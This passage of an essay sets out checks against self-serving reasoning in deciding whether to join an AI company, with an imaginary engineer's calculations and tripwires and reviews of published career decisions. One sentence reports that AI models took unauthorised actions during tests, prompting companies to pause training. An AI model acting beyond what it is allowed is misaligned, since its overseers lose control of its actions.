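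She should choose all three before hearing any of their answers, and send each the job description without the salary or her own figures. They should reply separately. If she tells them she thinks p is 90%, their answers will probably be close to 90%.

With p at 0.9, H_s at 1.2 and F_s at 0, accepting the job slightly reduces the total harm, by 0.08. If the middle answers from the three outsiders are instead 0.8, 1.0 and 0.3, accepting greatly increases the harm, by 1 − 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.44.

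She can find out which disagreement matters most by replacing her figures with the outsiders' one at a time. Accepting adds 0.04 with their p, 0.10 with their H_s, and 0.19 with their F_s. So she should first find out where rejected candidates go, and needn't spend another week on how quickly the company fills its posts.

The support for this check is indirect. In the experiments on self-interest, neutral observers in Zurich judged the sellers fairly accurately, but in Prague nearly everyone overestimated the puzzle-solvers, regardless of their own stake in the outcome. Outsiders can correct a bias that comes from the engineer's interests, but not a mistake they share with her. If all three have read the same article about a flood of applicants to AI companies, they are relying on a single source.

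The engineer may also benefit from having to explain herself to the outsiders. Axt and To describe a study in which groups chose an employee for a home for adolescents with criminal convictions. Some groups expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided, and these groups considered more of the applicants' attributes and did so more consistently. The engineer could promise the three outsiders a page on how she reached her figures, whatever she decides.

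If she can't find three suitable people, she could imagine someone who disagrees with her, guess that person's estimate and average it with her own. Axt and To report that this made people more accurate on questions such as the weight of a grand piano. Imagining a critic is a poor substitute for asking one, because she would be inventing the critic's knowledge as well as his opinion.

If she starts to explain why one of the three doesn't count, that is a sign that this check has failed. She may have a good reason, such as learning that he has applied for the same job, but she should ask whether she would have looked for it if he had agreed with her.

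### Write tripwires that someone else can enforce

One of the engineer's tripwires would be triggered if, after a year, she could not name a decision that her concern for safety had changed. As she wrote it, she alone would judge whether it had been triggered. By then she might have $300,000 in equity, and she might count a mild doubt she once expressed in a meeting as having changed a decision.

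A better version would read: "By 1 February 2028 I will name a decision about safety that went differently because of me, and a colleague who was there will confirm it to Ruth. If I can't, I will hand in my notice by 1 March." It has an observation, a date, a consequence and a named person. The colleague can confirm that something changed without telling Ruth any company secrets.

Ruth should have no shares in the company and no hope of working there, and she should be willing to annoy her friend. She also needs some power over the engineer. The engineer could give her $20,000 to hold, with instructions to donate it to a cause the engineer dislikes if the engineer has neither produced the evidence nor resigned by the set date. At least one tripwire should depend on public information, such as the company releasing a model without publishing the promised test results, so that Ruth can check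 it without asking anyone inside.

Not every tripwire should oblige her to leave. The company might drop a promised test, for example, because it has a better one. She could promise that if the company drops a test, she will stop work on the project until she has explained in writing why she should continue and Ruth has had a week to reply.

The evidence comes from other kinds of commitment. Axt and To describe students who did better after committing to evenly spaced deadlines, and an experiment in which choosing the criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias in a hiring task. In another study, some customers of a healthy food programme agreed to lose their discount if they didn't buy more healthy groceries over six months. They increased these purchases by 3.5% compared with customers who declined the deal or weren't offered it. Those who declined may have been less keen on healthy food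 anyway, and buying healthier groceries is much easier than resigning from a job.

An outsider can help, but only if people listen to them. After the wrongful conviction in the case Lenz and colleagues used, the Dutch police began bringing in an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory. Lenz and colleagues report some evidence that this encourages critical thinking, but say the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team's leader is to criticism.

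Tripwires often fail because of their timing. If $200,000 of her equity is due in March, a review in February will probably end in a decision to wait. She should set the review for just after a payment and write down now what leaving would cost her then. It would also help to keep living on roughly her old salary, since she can't easily resign if only this company's pay will cover her mortgage.

She may also rewrite the condition as the date approaches. To guard against this, she can change a tripwire only in writing, with Ruth's agreement and before the condition for leaving has been met. If she finds herself arguing in January about what "went differently" means, the tripwire is probably working. If the date passes and neither of them mentions it, the check has failed. A tripwire such as "if the company becomes reckless" won't work, because no single event would ever oblige her to admit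 that the company had become reckless.

### Change the industry, then the pay

The engineer can run two more checks in an evening. Neither has much evidence behind it, so she should use them only to find questions.

For the first, she imagines an engineer who makes cigarette production cheaper. Like her classmate who designs slot machines, he says that someone with fewer scruples would replace him. She should write down what she would ask him before believing this, such as who would replace him, how he knows, and how his scruples have affected the price of cigarettes. Then she should answer the same questions about herself.

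The tested procedure closest to judging a stranger's career by the same reasoning is asking people whether they would have thought as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. In both checks, a person keeps the reasoning fixed and changes whatever might be making her lenient. But judging a study is very different from judging a career, so evidence for the first check may not apply to the second.

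This check has gone wrong if she changes the subject, for example by saying that AI could cure diseases and cigarettes can't. That may be a good reason to work on AI, but it would be just as good if nobody could replace her, so it doesn't support the replaceability claim.

For the second check, she imagines the offer at half the pay. Half of $600,000 is still $120,000 more than she earns now, so she should then imagine it at $180,000, which would give her no raise. She should assume the company would still offer the runner-up the full $600,000. Otherwise the lower pay would make the post harder to fill, and she would have good reason to lower p.

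She then asks herself whether she would accept, and whether she would still put p at 90%. If she would refuse, the money is probably part of why she wants the job, but her claim about the runner-up could still be true. If her estimate of p would also fall, she should doubt the estimate, because nothing about the company or the other candidates has changed.

This test is easy to cheat on, because she can say "of course I'd do it for $180,000" without giving up any money. She also can't forget the real offer, and people often fail to ignore something they know, even when they agree they should. She would learn more by drafting a binding promise to give away everything she earns above her present salary in the first year, and seeing whether she is willing to sign it. If she isn't, she has learned something about her motives, though someone with large debts might refuse for good reasons.

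### Too much suspicion, and refusing in order to feel clean

A conscientious person can run these checks forever. She finds a reason to accept the job but distrusts it because she wants the money, then finds a reason to refuse but distrusts that too because her friends would admire her for refusing. Eventually she trusts none of her own reasoning, and the company hires someone else before she decides.

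Self-checks can lead someone to correct for the same bias twice. If the engineer lowers p from 90% to the outsiders' 80%, she has already allowed for her interest in the answer. If she then lowers it to 60% because she wants the job, the second reduction isn't based on anything about the company. Considering the opposite can also move an estimate too far. Axt and To mention that it may work partly by making people less certain, so that they move towards the middle of the scale. That helps someone who is too confident. But if the company has filled each of its last twelve vacancies within a month, 90% is a better estimate than 50%, even if 50% feels more humble.

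She should set a limit before she starts the checks, such as two weeks and one round of each. After that, only a new fact should reopen the question. Thinking of another way she might be fooling herself doesn't count unless it points to something she could look up.

A reason for refusing can be a rationalization too. Suppose the company offers her a different job, deciding whether models have passed their safety tests, and the runner-up has a record of approving whatever his managers want. She turns it down, saying that such companies are beyond saving and nobody inside can change anything. This may be true, but refusing also spares her from doing a frightening job and having to defend it to other people.

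She can apply the same checks to her refusal. She could write the best case for accepting, and ask the three outsiders how much a careful person could do in the job. Instead of imagining lower pay, she could imagine that nobody would ever learn she had turned the job down. She could also ask what she would think of a doctor who refused to work in a badly run prison, said that one doctor would make no difference, and never asked who was treating the prisoners instead.

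None of this counts against someone who refuses on principle, regardless of who would take her place. Her reason is the principle if she would still refuse when certain that refusing would lead to more harm. In that case, she should give the principle as her reason without adding that her refusal protects the public. Otherwise, she is relying on a prediction and needs as much evidence for it as she would need for accepting. She could also set a tripwire for her refusal by arranging to find out in six months who got the job and whether he has ever failed a model.

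### When the checks disagree

When the checks disagree, it is often only because they test different things. Suppose the engineer would refuse the job at $180,000, but the outsiders find that her taking it would reduce the total harm. Then she wants the job partly for the money, and her claim that taking it would reduce harm is also true. She can accept based on the outsiders' figures, but she needs tripwires more than someone who would do the job for less, because the money will still give her a reason to stay if the figures change.

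Conversely, she might pass the cigarette check and be willing to sign away the raise, while the outsiders put the added harm at 0.44. Her sincerity doesn't lower that estimate, so she should either find out what the outsiders got wrong or turn down the offer.

When two checks disagree, she shouldn't settle it by counting how many checks favor each answer, because five checks that all rely on her own impression of the runner-up amount to one piece of evidence. A fact that other people can verify should outweigh any estimate, hers or theirs. Without such a fact, she should generally trust an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer over one she made after hearing the salary. The exception is when she knows something relevant that the other person doesn't. She should then tell them and let them revise their estimate, since the fact should change it if it is as important as she thinks.

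Two well-informed outsiders may put the added harm at −0.2 and 0.3, and still disagree whatever else she asks the recruiter. She should then say that she doesn't know whether accepting would do more harm than good, rather than average the estimates to 0.05, which neither outsider believes and which would obscure how little anyone knows. The replaceability claim then can't justify taking the job. If she still wants to accept, she needs another reason that would justify the work even if nobody else would have done it.

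## Work one decision through and compare published ones

The engineer gives herself two weeks. She opens a file and emails it to Ruth after every entry. The people and figures in her record are imaginary.

### The engineer's record

*6 December 2026.* She lists her reasons for wanting the job, most important first. She would work on the best problem anyone has offered her, the job pays $420,000 more a year, and the company would otherwise hire someone who cares less about safety. She then writes that by the last reason she means the runner-up would do more damage in the job than she would, not that her choice changes nothing.

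She then works out the expected harm she would add by accepting, (H_m − F_m) − p(H_s − F_s). She would cause 1 unit of harm in the post and none in her present job. The runner-up, who has a 90% chance of getting the post if she declines, would cause 1.2 units there and none elsewhere. So accepting lowers the expected total harm by 0.08 units.

By 12 December, she has asked three outsiders for their own estimates. One replies that he has just applied there, so she leaves him out. The other two think the runner-up would probably go to a rival.

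| | p | H_s | F_s | Harm added by accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.08 |
| First outsider | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Second outsider | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

She and the first outsider disagree only about F_s, the harm the runner-up would do elsewhere. The second outsider differs from her on everything, so she puts his figures into her estimate one at a time. Accepting adds 0.04 to the total harm with his p, 0.01 with his H_s, and about 0.5 with his F_s. Settling their disagreement about how careless the runner-up is would therefore hardly change the result. If F_s really is 0.8, accepting would lower the total only if the runner-up would do nearly twice as much harm in the post as she would, and nobody has suggested he would do that much.

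*13 December.* She objects that the outsiders have counted everything the runner-up would do at the rival, as if the rival would have hired nobody in his place. She thinks her own company would fill her post 90% of the time, and a rival might do the same. In that case he adds only about 0.1 there, assuming that the person he displaces is much like him and leaves the field. With an 80% chance that he goes to a rival, F_s is 0.08, and accepting lowers the harm by 0.008, which is almost nothing.

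The objection is fair, but it only helps her if both companies have a fixed number of places. If they are instead short of people, so that each extra engineer adds half a job, then p is 0.5, F_s is 0.4, and accepting adds 1 − 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.6. If she treats the two companies alike, her answer lies between no difference and a good deal of harm. The outsiders have the same problem, because they assumed that her company has a queue of candidates while its rivals would make room for one more. That could be true, but they would need a reason to think so.

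She now needs to find out where the finalists go and whether the companies they join grow as a result. Her recruiter can tell her whether the post is one of a fixed number. She also has unanswered messages from recruiters at two rivals, and can ask them whether they would hire two people if two passed the interviews.

*17 December.* Her recruiter says there is one place and won't discuss other candidates. Through a friend, she traces three people the team rejected after a final interview. Two work at rivals and one went back to university. A recruiter at one rival says it hires everyone who passes, and one at the other says it has four places. So she guesses that the runner-up has a two-in-three chance of joining a rival and would add about 0.55 there, halfway between 0.1 and 1. That makes F_s about 0.37, and accepting adds 0.25.

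Three people and two recruiters are weak evidence for her estimate of F_s, but accepting would lower the harm only if that estimate were more than four times the true value.

*18 December.* She imagines the offer at lower pay. At $300,000, half the actual offer, she would still accept. At $180,000 she writes, "Only if I'd met the runner-up." Yet she had been about to accept $600,000 without knowing anything about the man she says she is keeping out. Her p stays at 90% throughout, so the money seems to have affected how much evidence she wants, but not that figure.

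### What each set of answers would support

| What she finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Finalists leave the field, or all the companies have fixed places | Saying that the job changes little. She would still need another reason to take it. |
| Finalists join rivals that hire everyone who passes | Refusing, unless something else she would do in the post prevents more harm |
| She can't find out | Leaving the replaceability claim out and deciding on her other reasons |
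| She would refuse at $180,000 | Neither answer, but firmer tripwires if she accepts |
| She thinks the work is wrong whoever does it | Refusing, whatever the figures |

Her own evidence is closest to the second row. She could decline on that basis, or look for something in the job that would outweigh the 0.25. Suppose the company agrees in writing to give her a seat on the group that decides when models are ready for release. She accepts and writes, "My main work probably adds harm. I'm betting that the seat prevents more." Someone else with the same record could reasonably think that a poor bet. But her reason for accepting no longer depends on the runner-up, and she has said what would have to be true for her to be right.

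Before signing, she writes three tripwires and gives Ruth $20,000 to hold.

1. "If the company releases a model before publishing the test results it promised, I stop work on training that day. I don't restart until I've explained in writing why I should and Ruth has had a week to reply."
2. "If the company uses savings from my work to bring forward a bigger training run, I ask within a month to change teams. If I haven't moved three months later, I resign."
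3. "By 1 February 2028 I name a release decision that I changed, on the terms Ruth and I have already agreed."

*2 August 2027.* Six months after starting, she reviews them. On 14 July the company began selling a new model as a "preview", and it published the test results nine days later. She had raised the missing results in the release group, but the group went ahead. She has worked on training ever since.

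She starts an email to Ruth: "By 'releases' I obviously meant full releases." There is some basis for this, since companies do sometimes show unfinished models to a few testers. But she agreed not to reword a tripwire once its condition had been met, and this one was met nineteen days ago. Ruth asks who could use the preview on 14 July. It was open to anyone with a credit card, not just a few testers.

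So the engineer stops work on training and writes the explanation she promised, including her point about previews and the fact that the results were good when they came. She hasn't promised to resign over this. If the explanation convinces Ruth, the engineer goes back to work and they add "including previews" to the tripwire for next time. If the engineer had simply reworded the condition instead, Ruth would never have had the chance to disagree. The group also heard the engineer's objection and released the model anyway, which is her first piece of evidence about the bet.

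### A philosopher joins Anthropic

Some people have published enough about a real decision for outsiders to apply the same steps to it. They wrote for readers, so they may have left out some of the checks they made.

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying how AI might transform or endanger the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explained why he was going to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's AI system, Claude, should behave. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. He also thinks everyone who joins Anthropic should face the serious chance that the company will play a part in a catastrophe.

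He applies the replaceability claim to companies. He thinks benefits such as better medicine don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only justifications that could work appeal to the possibility that somebody else would build it instead. In a footnote, he warns that people can make this argument badly, for example by adding "I want to be part of the action."

He says nearly the opposite about himself. He thinks his background makes him especially suited to the work, so he isn't claiming that anybody else would do it just as well. He therefore avoids the contradiction of an engineer who calls herself both easy to replace and badly needed. But he doesn't say who would otherwise have done the job, or how differently they would have done it.

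He comes close to F_s when he discusses the company. He imagines the AI industry without Anthropic and feels worse about it, then cautions in a footnote that one has to imagine what all of its staff would be doing instead. He doesn't say where he pictured them, and the answer could depend heavily on this, because the company looks better if they would be at less careful rivals than if they would be advising governments.

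The check he shows most fully is arguing the opposite case. He sets out half a dozen objections, such as that the company may do more harm than good and that it already employs too many of the people who worry about safety. He also objects to his own project on the grounds that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, so a better one wouldn't help much. At least one objection led him to act. He worried that the company would restrict what he could say in public, so before joining he agreed with it that it would have to approve only his writing about his work there.

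He says he will try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value, and he recognises that some risk of bias remains. When a reader asked why he was taking equity at all, he replied that the conflict of interest was real but that he wouldn't turn down so much money casually, mentioning donations, security, freedom and his family. He planned to accept it for now and keep reconsidering. He is unusually candid about the conflict, but the coin-jar experiment suggests that admitting a conflict doesn't remove it.

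His conditions for leaving are looser than the engineer's. He would consider leaving strongly warranted if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, and if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go. He sets no date and names nobody else to judge whether these conditions are met. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. One reader asked what conditions would show that the time had come, and anyone who holds such a view should be asked the same question.

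Another reader found the post "incredible" because it seemed to justify not joining and then concluded the opposite. This reader thought the writer was straining to defend a decision he already knew was wrong. Someone else replied that he probably disagreed about how strong the objections were. The text supports the reply better. A person who writes down strong objections and still goes ahead may be rationalizing or may have weighed them, and a person who hid them would be harder to correct. The critic also complained that the writer had ignored the option of opposing such companies from outside, but he did discuss it, answering that the world needs technical safety work as well as restraint. He left out the comparison with his own best alternative. He says that much of his uncertainty concerns this comparison, but he declines to explain his thinking.

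An AI tool that audits essays gave the post a B−. Its main criticism was that he said too little about how rationalization might lead many safety-minded researchers to similar justifications for joining. This is a better objection because it doesn't depend on knowing his motives. If fifty people learned the same argument from one another, their agreement doesn't count as fifty independent judgements. He mentions groupthink and the pull of colleagues' opinions, but only as risks after joining. One could test the criticism by asking people who turned down similar offers whether they had considered the same argument and where they thought it failed.

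Readers can't tell from the post whether he judged the work before he knew the pay, whether he would have gone for his old salary, or what people with no stake advised. He showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing, and neither was neutral. But the post is a public record of his views from before his first day, including how likely he thinks disaster is and where he disagrees with the typical Anthropic view. If he says something different in 2028, anyone can compare the two and ask him what he learned.

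### Advice to refuse, and the replies

"So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab" advises promising software engineers against joining these labs, without exception. Its central argument is that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman AI, that none is on track to make it safe, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses building more powerful models.

The essay argues that the claim "better me than the alternative" rests on three assumptions: that the newcomer won't do the job better than another engineer would, that her work will noticeably improve safety, and that she has no better way to help from outside because policy is doomed. The author grants that the first may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". The author thinks the second is usually false and calls the third an unforced error, since many policymakers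 are privately worried and much of the public wants regulation.

The third assumption is stronger than the claim needs. An engineer can think policy work is promising and also know that she would be terrible at it. The calculation depends on what she would do if she refused. If she would join a group that tests models independently and reduce harm by 0.3 there, F_m is −0.3 instead of 0. Even on her own optimistic figures for the runner-up, accepting then adds 1.3 − 1.08 = 0.22 to the harm. If she would stay in her present job, this part of the essay's argument doesn't apply to her.

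The essay leaves out what the rejected candidate would do instead. Including it would strengthen the author's case if the candidate would go to a rival.

One respondent asked how anyone will build safe AI if the companies building it employ nobody who knows how. Outside researchers can publish methods, but somebody inside has to use them. A defender of the essay answered that the other staff could follow a good enough manual written by outsiders. That seems optimistic, because nobody has written the manual and busy staff might not pay much attention to it.

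Another reader accused the essay of selective fatalism, arguing that if the companies have even a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, raising it to 20.01% would be an enormous achievement. A critic of this reply supposed that nonprofit researchers would succeed with 80% probability, given enough time, and asked whether joining a company would shorten that time. He said the gain would disappear if joining cut the nonprofits' chance by just 0.0025 percentage points.

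The arithmetic is correct if one success is enough and the two efforts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%. Adding 0.01 points to the companies' chance raises this by only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points, because the nonprofits would usually have succeeded anyway. Taking 0.0025 points from the nonprofits' chance lowers it by 0.0025 × 0.8, also 0.002 points. But the result depends on the 80%, which the critic made up for the sake of argument. If the nonprofits' chance were 20%, joining would have to lower it by 0.01 points, four times as much, to cancel the gain.

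The two eventually agreed that they differed mainly about whether the companies are seriously trying. The critic suspected that many people believe ordinary AI research will solve the problem because this lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. His opponent had heard the same suspicion about people who favour theoretical safety research, because their belief gets them pleasant nonprofit jobs. Neither suspicion is evidence about which kind of research works.

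The essay's author also argues the opposite case, giving five arguments for joining and admitting that one of them was hard to put strongly. The author proposes testing a company by whether it would notice that its efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. A claim that uses "always" needs a test like this, because otherwise no fact could change it. But the essay doesn't describe what passing would look like. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, but that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The author could count this as a pass or as a failure. Either verdict would be more convincing if the essay had said beforehand how long a pause would have to last.

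The essay doesn't state what its author would lose by changing their answer, or whether they consulted anyone who had joined such a company and thought joining was worthwhile.

### A researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned in September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of his post explaining why. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but think they must build the technology themselves because "they believe no one else will act responsibly".

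He is describing the replaceability claim as a company makes it, and he doesn't say that it is false. He objects that trying to make superintelligence safe in a hurry requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that a private company shouldn't make such a gamble. He also thinks the alternatives have improved, because recent incidents have made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. If he is right, a company that assumes its rivals will go ahead anyway is overlooking that it could help change what they do.

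He gave up equity by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six to receive any. Giving up equity is much better evidence that he could act against his financial interest than imagining a pay cut would be. It doesn't show that he is right about the race, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. A critic might say that the OpenAI equity he still held gave him a reason to attack its competitor, but he attacked both companies in the same post.

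Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. That is a claim about how his colleagues estimate H_s, the harm that a rival would do in their place, and outsiders can't easily check it. In Fortune (2026), the journalist Ian Krietzberg says that Coxon isn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he reveals no private information about what they do. Readers therefore have his judgement as an insider but few new facts to test it against. Krietzberg also complains that Coxon doesn't say what to do. This is only partly fair, because Coxon did mention a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though he offered nothing for the general reader.

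Two of Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him but didn't announce that they were leaving. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents Coxon as having decided that this reasoning wasn't a good enough reason to stay, and Hubinger as having decided that it was. But in the words it quotes, Hubinger says how dangerous he thinks the technology is and that the company is trying its best, and doesn't explain why he stays. He does safety research and Coxon trained models, so they could agree about the race and about which jobs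 make it worse, and still choose differently.

Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously, but a few months later he concluded that no company could be trusted with this. He may have left because a condition he had set in advance was met, or because he changed his mind after joining. Either could be a good reason to leave. Neither CTech nor Axios reports that he had set such a condition, so readers can't tell which it was.

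He also published no estimate of what his departure would do. If Anthropic replaced him within a month with someone equally good, its work would have slowed very little. If the replacement had fewer worries, the company might have become slightly less careful. But he resigned in public and urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep working. He was trying to lower p for everyone else, which a quiet resignation would not have done. He had some reason to think people would listen, since Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. To find out whether the appeal worked, someone would have to ask the companies' recruiters whether more candidates have turned them down since September, and ask the candidates why.
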